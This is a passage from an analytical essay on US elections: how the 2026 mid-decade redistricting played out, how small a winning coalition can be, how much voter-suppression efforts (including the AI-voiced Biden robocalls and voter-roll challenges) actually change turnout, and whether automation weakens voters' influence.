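The redrawing thus reduced the share of the vote Republicans needed by about 0.9 percentage points, or a million votes in an election with 110 million voters. The true figure is probably a little smaller, because Axios included the Missouri map that the courts later blocked. Even in 2012, Republicans needed far more than the theoretical minimum of a quarter of the vote.

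This is partly because no party draws every district. Democrats' new maps offset some of the Republican gains, and most states kept their old maps. If one party drew every district in a country, the number of votes needed to govern could fall much further, as it does in the ten-district example.

### Did the new maps backfire?

By 4 December 2026, Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races still to be called. Lee reports in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026) that no party had won so many since 1990. Democrats led the national vote by 14.1 points, according to Political Wire's *A Landslide by Any Measure* (2026).

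American reports usually give a party's lead over its rival, which changes by twice as much as its share of the vote. The move from Trump's 1.5-point lead to a 14.1-point Democratic lead was therefore a swing of 7.8 points in vote share. If every district swung that much, Republicans would lose every seat they held with a 3-point cushion and barely keep those with an 8-point cushion.

Many commentators concluded that Republicans had spread their voters across too many districts, a mistake Americans call a dummymander. Nichols (2026), in *The fatal assumption behind Republicans' redistricting strategy*, says the mapmakers had bet that the 2026 electorate would look like the 2024 one. Their clearest mistake was in Tennessee's 4th district, where they cut Trump's winning margin from 44 points to 24 by moving Republican voters elsewhere. The Democrat appeared to have won there by 280 votes.

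The CNN analyst Aaron Blake, quoted in Political Wire's *What the GOP Gerrymandering Backfire Means for 2028* (2026), also concludes that Republicans lost seats because of the effort. He attributes this mainly to North Carolina, where Democrats took at least six Republican seats. Bisognano, who runs the Democrats' redistricting committee, called the Republican plan an "utter and complete failure" and counted a net loss of 11 seats in eight states.

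These counts compare the seats that Republicans won in 2026 with the seats they held before. Republicans would have lost many of those seats under any map, so the counts don't measure the effect of the new boundaries. Bisognano's total also includes a seat lost in Missouri, which used its old map.

A better comparison is to apply the 2026 swing to the old districts. In Texas's 23rd district, for example, Trump won by 16 points in 2024 under the old lines and would have won by 15 under the new ones. The Republican lost the new district by 8 points in 2026, a swing of 23 points. With the same swing, the party would have lost the old district too.

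In *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, Trende (2026) compares results under the new maps with likely results under the old ones in several states. In North Carolina, he found a typical swing of 17.4 points in the parties' margin. Applying that swing to the old map gives Democrats ten of 14 seats, the same number they were winning under the new one. In Texas, he thinks the new map probably didn't lose Republicans any seats. They won one of the five seats they targeted and lost two others that they would probably have lost anyway. In Tennessee, they gained Memphis and lost the 4th district, so the map made no net difference. The new lines in Florida may have saved two Republican seats.

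Trende's method also attributes less of the Democrats' gain in California to the way they drew the districts. Republicans held nine of the state's 52 seats before the election, and he estimates that the swing in votes alone would have left them with five, or perhaps four.

Utah is the most surprising case. The court struck down the old map for breaking the state's anti-gerrymandering law. It then packed Salt Lake City's Democrats into one district, which they won, and left three strongly Republican districts elsewhere. Trende's calculation suggests that three Republicans could have lost under the old map, so Democrats may have gained one seat but given up the chance of two more.

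The method assumes that people would have voted the same way whichever district they were in. Trende acknowledges that the *Callais* ruling may have brought more Black voters to the polls, and that members whose districts changed faced voters who didn't know them. If the new maps made people angry enough to vote, the redrawing caused part of the swing, and he understates the damage to Republicans. He also acknowledges that Republicans in Texas and North Carolina might have done better with a more defensive map than with either the old or the new one.

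The *New York Times* analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026) found that only North Carolina's map backfired, and barely. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, estimates that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. He thinks they gained in Texas and Florida, and describes North Carolina as a possible dummymander, a gerrymander that backfires on the party that drew it.

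The *Times* also estimated that if every state's map had been drawn by methods that ignore party, Democrats might have come close to 290 seats, or two-thirds of the House. Much of the difference from the actual maps comes from older gerrymanders. Georgia, for example, did not redraw its map for 2026, but the *Times* thinks Democrats would have won many more seats there under a map drawn without regard to party.

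On balance, the new maps probably saved Republicans a few seats, far fewer than the 15 they had targeted. The maps might have mattered much more in a closer election. About two months before the vote, Axios' *The math behind a Democratic wave* estimated how many seats Democrats would win under several possible national results. The last row of the table shows the actual result.

| National result | Democratic seats |
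|---|---|
| Republicans lead by 6.5 points | 182 |
| Republicans lead by 1.5 points, as in 2024 | 199 |
| Democrats lead by 6 points | 221 |
| Democrats lead by 8.5 points | 230 |
| Democrats lead by 14.1 points (actual) | 260 |

Democrats gain 31 seats from the first 10-point improvement on the 2024 result and 30 more from the next 5.6 points. That fits the idea that the swing exceeded the safety margins in many districts at once. The comparison is rough because the earlier rows are simulations, while the real result also depended on the candidates.

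Democrats would probably have lost the House even if they had won the popular vote by 3 points. The Harvard law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos told Axios that this makes 2028 the greater danger. The size of a majority also matters. With 260 members, the Democratic leadership can lose 42 votes and still have 218, but with 220 it could lose only two, so almost any small faction could block a bill.

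### Fair between parties, with fewer close seats

A national map can favor neither party and still make most voters unimportant to both. For example, two states might each have ten close districts. Republicans redraw one state to have six safe Republican seats and four safe Democratic ones, and Democrats do the reverse in the other. Each party now has ten seats, so the biases cancel nationally. But none of the 20 seats is close any more, so neither party has much reason to court the voters in them.

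*Widespread partisan gerrymandering mostly cancels nationally, but reduces electoral competition* (Kenny et al., 2023) compared the House maps drawn after the 2020 census with simulated ones. It found that gerrymandering gave Republicans only about two extra seats on average, but made the House less responsive to changes in the national vote. An Associated Press analysis, which doesn't separate gerrymandering from geography, found that Republicans won about 25 more seats than expected from their share of the vote in 2016 and 10 more in 2020. In 2024, the biases in different states almost exactly cancelled.

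The number of close seats kept falling. The Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, counted 87 competitive districts before the latest redistricting and 77 after it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats must win 57 out of 77 competitive House seats*. By May 2026, Cook rated only 16 seats as toss-ups (Bloomberg Government's *Control of US House Hinges on Historically Low Number of Seats* (2026)).

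Redrawing is only part of the cause. Voters have also become more loyal to one party and more likely to live near people who agree with them. The number of districts that backed one party's candidate for president and the other party's candidate for the House fell from 83 in 2008 to 16 in 2024.

The election showed how unreliable these labels can be. Democrats gained 45 seats, nearly three times the number of toss-ups in May. Before the vote, Rodden had warned in *Did Mid-Decade Redistricting Make Congressional Districts Less Competitive?* that the count of safe seats depends on how far one trusts the 2024 presidential result to predict later elections. Politicians who thought a 15-point margin let them ignore most of their voters made the same mistake British Conservatives made before 2024.

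Cracking can make seats more competitive. In the ten-district example, a party that wins six seats with 53 per cent of the vote in each has to worry about voters in all six. If it raises its share to 58 per cent, it needs more votes in total but can pay less attention to most of those voters. The map that lets a party win a majority with the fewest votes is therefore different from the map that lets politicians ignore the most voters. Legislators who care mainly about their own seats may prefer the second map, especially after a year like 2026.

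### Who chooses the member for a safe seat?

In a safe seat, the deciding election is usually the stronger party's primary, where it chooses its candidate. OPB's *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive* (2026) reported in February that primaries would in effect decide more than 90 per cent of that year's House races. Far fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections. Unite America, which campaigns for open primaries, estimates that about 7 per cent of eligible voters effectively elected 87 per cent of the House in 2024.

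In a district with 550,000 eligible voters, 7 per cent is 38,500 people. If two candidates run in the primary, just over 19,000 votes are enough to win. If four run and the state doesn't require a runoff, fewer than 10,000 could be enough. Suppose a party won all 218 seats it needs for a majority in districts like this, each with a two-candidate primary. About 4.2 million primary voters, less than 2 per cent of the national electorate, would be enough to choose that majority.

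That figure exaggerates how few people the party must satisfy. A member also needs the party's other supporters to vote in November, and 2026 showed that even a very large majority can disappear. Primary voters may also want much the same policies as the party's other supporters, in which case pleasing them pleases a much larger group. Voters in the district who don't support the party lose influence most clearly. Democrats in a safe Republican seat, for example, usually have no say in choosing between the Republican candidates unless the primary is open to them.

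AI may add little to targeting in such a small contest, because public records in many states already show who voted in each party's last primary, and a campaign can use them to list likely voters. If a campaign used AI to text all 38,500 voters and 0.9 per cent replied, as in the Wisconsin court race, it would start only about 350 conversations. Fifty volunteers who each knocked on 40 doors a day could visit every voter on the list in about three weeks.

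## Can a party win by lowering its opponents' turnout?

A party can win a close race by getting some of its rival's supporters to stay at home, but the best experiment suggests that even an expensive advertising campaign deters very few people from voting. AI makes it cheaper to choose which opposing supporters to target, contact them and search the electoral register for reasons to remove them, but there is little evidence so far that AI makes them less likely to vote.

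### Two votes, one vote and half a vote

Suppose 1,000 people vote and a party is losing 480 to 520. The table shows three ways it could win by a vote or two.

| What the party does | Result | Votes it needs to win |
|---|---|---|
| Converts 21 of its rival's voters | 501–499 | 501 |
| Deters 41 of its rival's voters | 480–479 | 480 |
| Gets 41 more of its own supporters to vote | 521–520 | 521 |

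Persuading an opponent's supporter to switch sides moves the margin by two votes, while keeping that person at home moves it by only one. Deterring voters is therefore the better use of money only if it costs less than half as much per person as changing their minds.

Mobilising a supporter also moves the margin by one vote, but it makes the winning coalition larger instead of smaller. Each extra vote raises the number needed for a majority by half a vote, and each missing vote lowers it by half. The party that deters 41 opponents wins with the 480 voters it already had, without offering anyone anything new.

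A party loses votes if a message meant to keep its opponents at home also deters its own supporters. Suppose the message goes to 10,000 people and deters one in 100, whichever party they support. If 55 per cent of recipients are opponents and the rest are supporters, the opponents lose 55 votes and the party loses 45, a net gain of 10. If 95 per cent are opponents, the net gain is 90. Better predictions of whom people support can therefore increase the gain from the same message ninefold. The party also needs to know who is likely to vote, since it gains nothing by sending the message to opponents who would have stayed at home anyway.

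### What AI could do

Campaigns use public records of who voted in past elections to decide which supporters need a reminder. AI could better predict which supporters need one and answer questions about where and how to vote, but more messages won't necessarily produce more votes. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three randomised trials in which online advertising did not raise registration among under-registered groups, although the ads reached many people and got a fairly high response.

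Handwritten postcards seem to work better. Progressive Turnout Project and The Movement Cooperative's *Optimizing Two Waves of People-Powered Postcards* (2023) reports that postcards raised turnout in all five of their field experiments. The organisers were evaluating their own programme, but one of the experiments covered 5.3 million voters. More than 100,000 volunteers wrote the cards. AI could easily produce the text, but part of the effect may come from a stranger having taken the trouble to write.

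When a campaign chooses which voters to mobilise, it leaves the others out. If both parties use models that lead them to contact regular voters, people who rarely vote may hear from neither. Proposals published by the Knight First Amendment Institute would counter this by giving cash grants to parties that produce more turnout than their historical average, and by limiting "look-alike" targeting, in which a platform finds people who resemble those a campaign already reaches.

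A campaign can discourage its opponents' supporters from voting by criticising their candidate, telling them that voting is pointless or lying about the voting rules. AI can write a different version of the message for each person and imitate a familiar voice.

The remaining method is to remove opponents from the register, or make them prove they belong on it. Software can compare the register with lists of people who have moved, died or registered elsewhere. But false matches are common when many people have the same name. If a state has 1,000 registered women called Maria Garcia, with birth dates spread evenly over 60 years, about 23 pairs of them will share a name and birth date. A program that compares only those two details will treat each pair as one person. Ten women who share a rarer name would almost never produce such a match. If one party's supporters more often have common names,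 it will lose more votes to these errors, even if nobody intended that.

Better AI could reduce the errors by also comparing addresses and middle names. But it could help activists file more challenges than officials have time to check.

### The New Hampshire robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call from a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It told them to "save" their vote for November, although voting in the primary would not have stopped them from voting in November too.

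Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had organised the calls. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, a street magician made the recording with commercial software for $150. Kramer had the caller ID show the phone number of someone linked to a campaign for Biden, and 9,581 calls went out in one evening. The League of Women Voters, which sued him, says the whole operation took 36 hours.

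AI generated the voice but apparently didn't choose whom to call. Kramer's list was a file of people who had voted in the Democrats' 2020 primary. Nobody seems to have measured whether the calls lowered turnout, but if they deterred one recipient in 50, they prevented about 190 votes. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the three voters who joined the League's lawsuit all realised that the call was fake and voted.

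The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. But in June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, as reported in NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. He also argued that the state's voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was only a straw poll that the national party had not approved.

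The civil case required less proof, and Kramer never appeared in court to defend himself. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of the three voters and banned him from making such calls nationwide. He told reporters he would not pay, and he has also refused to pay the FCC's fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The $1 million settlement may do more to prevent a repeat, because a phone company has a business to protect and can refuse to carry suspicious calls.

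Soon after the primary, the FCC confirmed that its restrictions on artificial voices cover AI ones. In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC for permission to make AI-voiced political calls to mobile phones without the recipients' consent. The FCC said it had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). State laws against deepfakes may be harder to defend. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that Montana's law on election deepfakes violated the constitutional right to free speech, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

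### Challenging and matching voter records

Some American states let any voter challenge another person's registration. In December 2020, before two US Senate elections in Georgia, the conservative group True the Vote announced challenges to about 364,000 registrations there, based largely on postal change-of-address records. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one official about 30 years of full-time work. Fair Fight, a voting-rights group, sued under the same part of the Voting Rights Act that New Hampshire voters later used against Kramer. Fair Fight lost in January 2024, although the judge strongly criticised the reliability of True the Vote's list.

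Activists have since used EagleAI, a program that compares registrations with other public records and helps users prepare challenges. Despite its name, the program mostly does ordinary record matching. No study seems to have measured how many eligible people such challenges have kept from voting.

The federal government has tried to match records on a much larger scale. The Justice Department sued 30 states and Washington, D.C., for their unredacted voter rolls, but courts threw out the vast majority of the cases, according to ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump's DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026). WZID's *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice's lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge in New Hampshire ruled that federal law did not entitle the department to the state's voter database. The last district court ruled in November 2026, leaving the department without a win in any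 of the cases, according to Childers's *DOJ ends winless in voter roll crusade* (2026).

The administration also got data from states that gave it their rolls voluntarily, and tens of millions of voters' details went through SAVE, a federal system for checking immigration status. A judge found the expanded system unlawful in June (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*). In September an appeals court declined to revive it immediately (Rivas, 2026, *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*).

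In October a judge struck down the Justice Department's wider plan to check state rolls against immigration databases and press states to remove people. The ruling also covered rolls that states had handed over voluntarily (Rivas, 2026, *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade*). But the legal position before the election was not entirely clear. According to the title of a video in CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls* (2026), the Supreme Court allowed the use of a database to review voter rolls, so officials may have been able to use SAVE again.

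The administration said it was looking for people who had registered illegally. There is no clear evidence that it used recent AI for this, or that the checks changed turnout. Its main difficulty was getting legal permission to use the records, and better software would not have solved that.

### How much do these methods change turnout?

The strongest evidence on advertising comes from an $8.9 million campaign in 2020 by Acronym, a left-leaning organisation that advertised against Trump and for Biden in five battleground states. *2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compares the turnout of 1.7 million people Acronym tried to reach with that of nearly 290,000 similar people, chosen at random, from whom it withheld its ads. Over eight months, the ads appeared an average of 754 times to each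 person Acronym reached.

The ads had no detectable effect on average turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people a model classed as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the fall among Trump leaners was no larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Facebook could find only about 60 per cent of the people on Acronym's list, so the effect on those who saw the ads may have been closer to half a point.

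Even if the estimates are right, the campaign bought very few votes through turnout. Applied to all 3.3 million people Acronym targeted, they imply about 3,500 extra voters among Biden leaners and 2,600 fewer among Trump leaners. But the Biden leaners had "Trump support scores" of 30 to 40 out of 100. If about 35 per cent of them backed Trump, many of the extra votes went to the wrong candidate. The same problem applies to the Trump leaners, some of whom would have voted for Biden. Biden's lead would have grown by only about 1,800 votes across five states, at a cost of $4,900 each. With perfect knowledge of who supported whom, the same changes in turnout would have been worth about 6,000 votes. (These figures leave out anyone the ads persuaded to switch sides, which was their main purpose.)

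In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no detectable effect on turnout. Parties had aimed most of the presidential ads at their own supporters.

Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in a study of deliberate suppression, *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*. Before the 2016 election, they recruited a sample of American adults and had them install a tool that recorded the Facebook ads they saw. They then looked up who had voted. They counted an ad as suppression if it called for a boycott, gave false voting information, promoted a third party or attacked the candidate of the viewer's own side. Some of these ads came from Russia's Internet Research Agency, which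 had posed as a Black American group and told people not to vote.

Kim and colleagues compared people who saw voter suppression ads with people who didn't, weighting the groups to match on 35 characteristics, including voting history. They found that 65.9 per cent of those who saw the ads voted, compared with 67.8 per cent of those who didn't. Non-white voters in mostly non-white counties of battleground states received the most suppression ads, and the researchers estimated that the ads lowered these voters' turnout by 17 points.

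That last figure is very hard to believe when 754 appearances of Acronym's ads moved turnout by less than half a point. It comes from a small subgroup, and the estimates for some subgroups are imprecise. The 1.9-point average is more plausible but still uncertain, because nobody assigned the ads at random. Advertisers may have chosen people who were already losing interest in voting, in ways that the 35 characteristics don't capture. A check using turnout in 2012, before the ads ran, found no sign of this. However, people who saw suppression ads did not vote significantly less than either people who saw only other political ads or people who saw no political ads.

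Kim and colleagues say the average effect amounts to 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. That is 1.9 per cent of about 250 million people, roughly the entire adult population, so they seem to have assumed that every adult saw a suppression ad. If only one in five did, the total would be about 930,000.

Critics often accuse Republicans of using strict voter-identification laws to lower Democratic turnout. In *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters*, Cantoni and Pons (2021) compared changes in turnout between 2008 and 2018 in states that adopted such laws with changes elsewhere. Using 1.6 billion observations, they found no negative effect on registration or turnout, overall or for any group by race, sex, age or party. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for the laws' effect on non-white turnout relative to white turnout runs from a fall of 0.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.2. The laws could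 still stop some individuals from voting, but they seem a poor way to win elections.

### How close would the race have to be?

The next table shows the most that effects of this size could achieve. It assumes 100,000 eligible voters, split evenly between two parties, of whom 60,000 normally vote. It also assumes that one party reaches all 50,000 of the other party's supporters and nobody else.

| Fall in opponents' turnout | Votes removed | Largest lead it could overturn | Cut in votes needed for a majority |
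|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points (Trump leaners in 2020) | 150 | 0.25% of votes cast | 75, or 0.25% |
| 1.86 points (suppression ads in 2016) | 930 | 1.55% of votes cast | 465, or 1.55% |

Real campaigns reach fewer people and misjudge whom some of them support. If 95 per cent of recipients were opponents and the ads lowered all recipients' turnout by 0.3 points, the Trump campaign would have had to reach 3.9 million people to overturn Biden's lead of 10,457 votes in Arizona. That is more people than voted there. With the larger effect, reaching about 625,000 people would have been enough.

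The Democrat appeared to have won Tennessee's 4th district by 280 votes in 2026. Even the smaller effect could have changed the winner if the ads had reached 104,000 people. That is a large part of a House district, but a well-funded campaign could try to reach that many.

The same arithmetic applies to the debate over Russian interference in 2016. Trump won Wisconsin by less than 0.8 points. If suppression ads lowered turnout by 1.86 points, they would have had to reach about half of Hillary Clinton's potential supporters in the state to account for his win. Russia's Facebook ads cost about $150,000. At the $4.46 per voter that Acronym spent, this would pay for an equally intense campaign aimed at about 34,000 people, and a 0.3-point drop in their turnout would remove about 100 votes. Aggarwal and colleagues call it implausible that the Russian ads changed enough people's turnout to decide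 the election. Kim and colleagues' estimate also covers many other anonymous advertisers, so the two studies disagree less about Russia than they seem to.

Turnout manipulation therefore matters more for who wins a close race than for how many people a government must satisfy. Even in the most favourable case in the table, a party needs more than 98 per cent of the votes it needed before. AI could shrink the winning coalition much this way only if it were far better at discouraging voters than anything researchers have measured. That is possible, since AI conversations change opinions more than ads do, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether a chatbot can talk people out of voting.

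### When does it backfire?

An attempt to deter voters can raise turnout if those voters or their sympathisers learn of it in time to vote. If a campaign deters 2 per cent of 10,000 opponents, it removes 200 votes. But if news of the attempt reaches another 100,000 opponents and prompts one in 500 of them to vote when they otherwise would not have, that adds 200 votes and the campaign gains nothing.

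This gives a campaign a strong reason for secrecy. In 2020 Britain's Channel 4 News reported on a database in which Trump's 2016 campaign had marked more than 3.5 million Black Americans for "deterrence", as described in Free Press' *New report raises concerns Facebook and 2016 Trump campaign colluded* (2020). One of the Wisconsin voters on the list responded with defiance, according to Common Dreams (2020). But by then the election was four years in the past, so her anger could not affect it. (Black turnout did fall in 2016, but Barack Obama had been on the ballot at the two previous elections, so the fall isn't good evidence that the deterrence worked.)

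Organisations can also respond on voters' behalf. The League of Women Voters spent staff time correcting Kramer's message, and *American Democracy and Voter Suppression* suggests that suppression and counter-mobilisation may keep provoking each other. Cantoni and Pons found no sign of such a reaction to voter identification laws in campaign donations or in people's reported political engagement. But non-white voters did become 4.7 percentage points more likely to hear from a campaign, which Cantoni and Pons think might have offset modest effects of the laws.

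That extra contact could have hidden only a very small fall in turnout. If hearing from a campaign makes a person 5 percentage points more likely to vote, contacting another 4.7 per cent of the group raises its turnout by about 0.24 points. To cancel a one-point fall, each contact would have to raise the chance of voting by about 21 points.

Angry voters can also overcome some methods more easily than others. Someone who hears a faked Biden voice on Sunday can still vote on Tuesday, but someone who learns at the polling station that officials have removed her from the register may be unable to cast a ballot that counts, however angry she is. A party worried about backlash would therefore prefer obstacles that voters discover late. Early notice would protect against this by giving voters time to react, and election-day registration would make a removal easy to reverse.

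The November 2026 midterms might provide a test, because the fight over voter rolls was very public. Redrawing districts that had elected Black voters' preferred candidates may also have brought more Black voters to the polls. But states can take months to update their records of who voted, and no study seems to have separated either effect from the general swing against Republicans.

### What covert targeting hides

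Where turnout records are public, researchers can find out who voted much more easily than who received a message. Online ads appear only to the people an advertiser or platform selects, and private calls and texts may leave no public trace. Kim and colleagues had to recruit about 13,500 people to install their tracking tool. Even a panel that large would probably miss a small campaign. If the New Hampshire robocalls had been Facebook ads shown to 9,581 people, a random national panel of 10,441 adults would have included, on average, fewer than one of them.

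Average results can also hide changes in opposite directions. Acronym's experiment had almost no effect on overall turnout, but Biden leaners seem to have voted slightly more and Trump leaners slightly less.

AI would make suppression harder to recognise. Kim and colleagues found suppression ads by searching for terms common in known examples, such as Russian ads. If a language model wrote each voter a different message, the messages might have no common terms to search for. A message could also discourage a particular person from voting without mentioning it, for example by reminding a disappointed supporter of a promise her party broke.

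Better targeting would also make the effect harder to estimate. A campaign might use a model to target people with a 50 per cent chance of voting, while untargeted people who look the same to researchers have a 55 per cent chance. Turnout would then be 5 points lower in the targeted group even if the messages did nothing. If the campaign instead targeted regular voters, because it had more to gain by deterring them, comparing the two groups could hide a real effect.

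Campaigns can avoid this problem by withholding messages from a random group, as Acronym did. A campaign trying to keep people from voting could run the same experiment to learn how well its methods worked, but it would have good reason not to publish the results. Kim and colleagues point out that existing rules mostly cover how much campaigns spend and what their ads say, and rarely whom they target. An archive that recorded each ad's intended audience and how many people saw it would let researchers look for suppression without knowing anyone's name.

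An archive of campaign messages would not help researchers study neglect. When both parties use models that lead them to ignore people who rarely vote, there are no messages to archive, and the resulting low turnout looks like ordinary apathy. Researchers would need the campaigns' contact lists, or would need to survey people regularly about whether any party had contacted them.

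## Does a vote lose force when the voter's work is no longer needed?

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. But governments also need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives them a reason to look after people whose votes they don't need. If AI took over the work, that reason would weaken. Some democracies seem to spend money less well when it doesn't come from local taxpayers, but so far there is no clear sign that AI has made voters easier to ignore.

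### The argument and its missing step

A government that taxes wages and spending gains when people are healthy, educated and productive. It also relies on most people to pay taxes without being forced, on officials to carry out policies, and on soldiers and police to follow orders they could refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that these needs may do more than elections to make states serve their citizens. If AI met those needs instead, a government would lose less by neglecting people.

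Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar case in *The Intelligence Curse*, using schools as an example. They argue that parents may always want human teachers, but a state has less reason to pay for schools if the pupils will never earn taxable wages.

But those parents can vote. If a government closes their schools, they can elect one that reopens them, whatever their children go on to earn. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why losing economic importance would weaken people who can still remove the government.

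Part of the explanation is that elections mainly protect the people a government needs to win. Suppose a country has 100 people, each of whose work brings in 1 unit of tax, and a government that needs only its own 51 voters. Health care for the other 49 costs 15 units, but without it, illness would halve the tax they bring in, a loss of 24.5 units. The government therefore gains by paying for their care, even though it doesn't need their votes. If AI came to supply 80 of the 100 units, each person's work would bring in only 0.2, and the same illness would reduce tax by only 4.9 units. Paying for their care would then cost the government more than it saved.

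| | People supply all the revenue | AI supplies 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost if the 49 have no health care | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Cost of their health care | 15 | 15 |
| Government's net gain from providing it | 9.5 | −10.1 |

Before automation, the government pays for the health care of people who voted against it because this makes it money. After automation, it gains more by spending the 15 units on its own supporters. It still needs 51 votes, and the only change is how much money it loses by neglecting everyone else.

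Even then, the 49 have some power. They need only two of the 51 to change sides to become the majority, and a government that doesn't know who will support it next time has a reason to keep some of the 49 content. The people most at risk are those who lose at every election, such as a permanent minority or the weaker party's voters in safe seats.

Pensioners show that people can keep political influence without much economic leverage. They can't strike and armies don't recruit them, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. The main reason is probably that they vote in large numbers. Younger voters also support pensions, because they expect to draw them someday and because retired people have worked for theirs. People who had never been able to find work might get less sympathy.

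### How automation could weaken the majority too

The most obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that this would give the state leverage over its citizens. A party that dislikes how a town votes can't easily change its residents' wages, but it might be able to change their state payments.

The secret ballot would limit this leverage, since the party could reward only whole areas. In the earlier example of a contingent prize in an electorate of 100,000, one vote raised a large group's chance of winning by about 0.3 percentage points. If the prize were an extra $200 a month for four years, or $9,600, supporting the party would be worth about $29 to a voter. If the party could put a whole income of $2,000 a month at stake, the figure would be $288. Voters in small towns would face more pressure. A law fixing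 the same payment for everyone would remove the leverage as long as politicians couldn't easily change the law.

Automation could also affect how well voters judge their governments. In the model in *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026), people use what they learn at work to assess policies, and politicians put more effort into good policy when voters can recognise it. In the paper's example of a port, a customs specialist can judge a new inspection rule, but someone who coordinates customs, ships and trains is better placed to judge a plan to expand the whole port. Voters understand complicated policies better if AI takes over specialist tasks, because more of the remaining workers are coordinators, and less well if AI takes over coordination. Firms automate whichever saves them more money, without considering the effect on elections.

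The evidence linking jobs to political knowledge is limited. Dutch workers answered questions about family policy more accurately when their jobs gave them relevant knowledge, but people may choose jobs in subjects they already care about. The model also concerns changes in what people do at work, so it applies less to a world in which few people have jobs. People in that world might understand the economy less but have more time to follow politics.

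Finally, an election removes a government only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers refuse to keep the loser in power. Replacing these people with machines that obeyed the leader could make everyone's vote worthless. But that would end democracy, a much larger change than shrinking the winning coalition. It would depend on who controlled the machines, and could happen even if every voter still had a job.

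### Can elections repair the damage?

Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects elections to keep working in rich democracies. When an economic shock hurts many voters, politicians who want to stay in office have to respond, for example with training, redistribution or limits on the technology. If the response works, people go on supporting democracy. Boix calls this process re-equilibration and thinks it can work as long as the shock isn't too large or sudden.

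He also finds reassurance in history. Democracy collapsed 69 times between 1800 and 2007. Half of the collapses were in countries with an income per head below $2,500, and none was in a country above $10,000.

That record may be a poor guide to an automated economy. In almost every rich democracy so far, most people's income has come from work, so the figures can't show whether wealth protects democracy by itself or only when the state also needs skilled workers. Von Knebel points out that the Gulf monarchies have become rich without becoming democratic. He also cites research finding that economic development helps prevent democratic decline from starting but doesn't help stop it afterwards. Only about a fifth of democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid a complete breakdown.

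Boix makes his forecast conditional on politicians answering to the public, and he worries that the owners of AI could use their growing wealth to influence those politicians. The richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave between 10 and 15 per cent of contributions to federal campaigns until the early 1990s, and 40 per cent in 2012. Trade unions lost much of their ability to compete with that money as their membership fell from about a third of American workers just after the Second World War to about a tenth when Boix was writing.

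He also describes how voters could lose an ally. In the twentieth century, businesses needed healthy and educated workers, so they had reason to support public spending on health and schools. AI companies that employ few people may oppose that spending. This is probably the most convincing version of the missing step. Voters would keep their votes, but would have to win arguments about public spending without employers' support, and perhaps against their opposition.

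Boix thought AI would most likely replace less skilled workers while firms still needed highly skilled ones. But Chueri and Törnberg (2026) point out in *Meeting the Coming Wave* that generative AI is now entering occupations that long seemed safe from automation. If AI displaced lawyers and programmers as well as drivers, far more voters would want help, and a party would find it harder to ignore them. The same change would leave fewer voters with money to give to campaigns.

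### Did people get the vote because the state needed them?

If rulers granted the vote in return for work and military service, they might try to withdraw it when they no longer needed either. Scholars disagree about why rulers granted it, and their explanations have different implications for AI.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites in countries such as Britain extended the vote to prevent revolution. Promising the poor more money would not have been enough, because elites could have broken the promise once the danger passed. The vote gave poorer people lasting influence over policy. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's 1832 reform, reportedly said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

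Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more likely to be democracies. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a general strike or a mutiny can threaten a government even if few citizens own guns. The power of a strike also depends on the state needing people's work.

If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, the vote was valuable because it would outlast the threat that produced it, so workers who lost the power to strike would not automatically lose the vote. Elites would still have to take it away or find ways around it. AI matters mainly because surveillance and automated policing could make that easier.

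Another explanation for the spread of voting rights is that rulers needed mass armies. Offering political rights made it easier to recruit soldiers, and von Knebel notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Wars also required higher taxes, and citizens demanded a say in return. But when Britain ended conscription in the early 1960s and the United States did so in 1973, neither took the vote away from the young men it no longer drafted. This suggests that voting rights can outlast the need for soldiers that helped produce them, although both governments still needed those men as workers and taxpayers.

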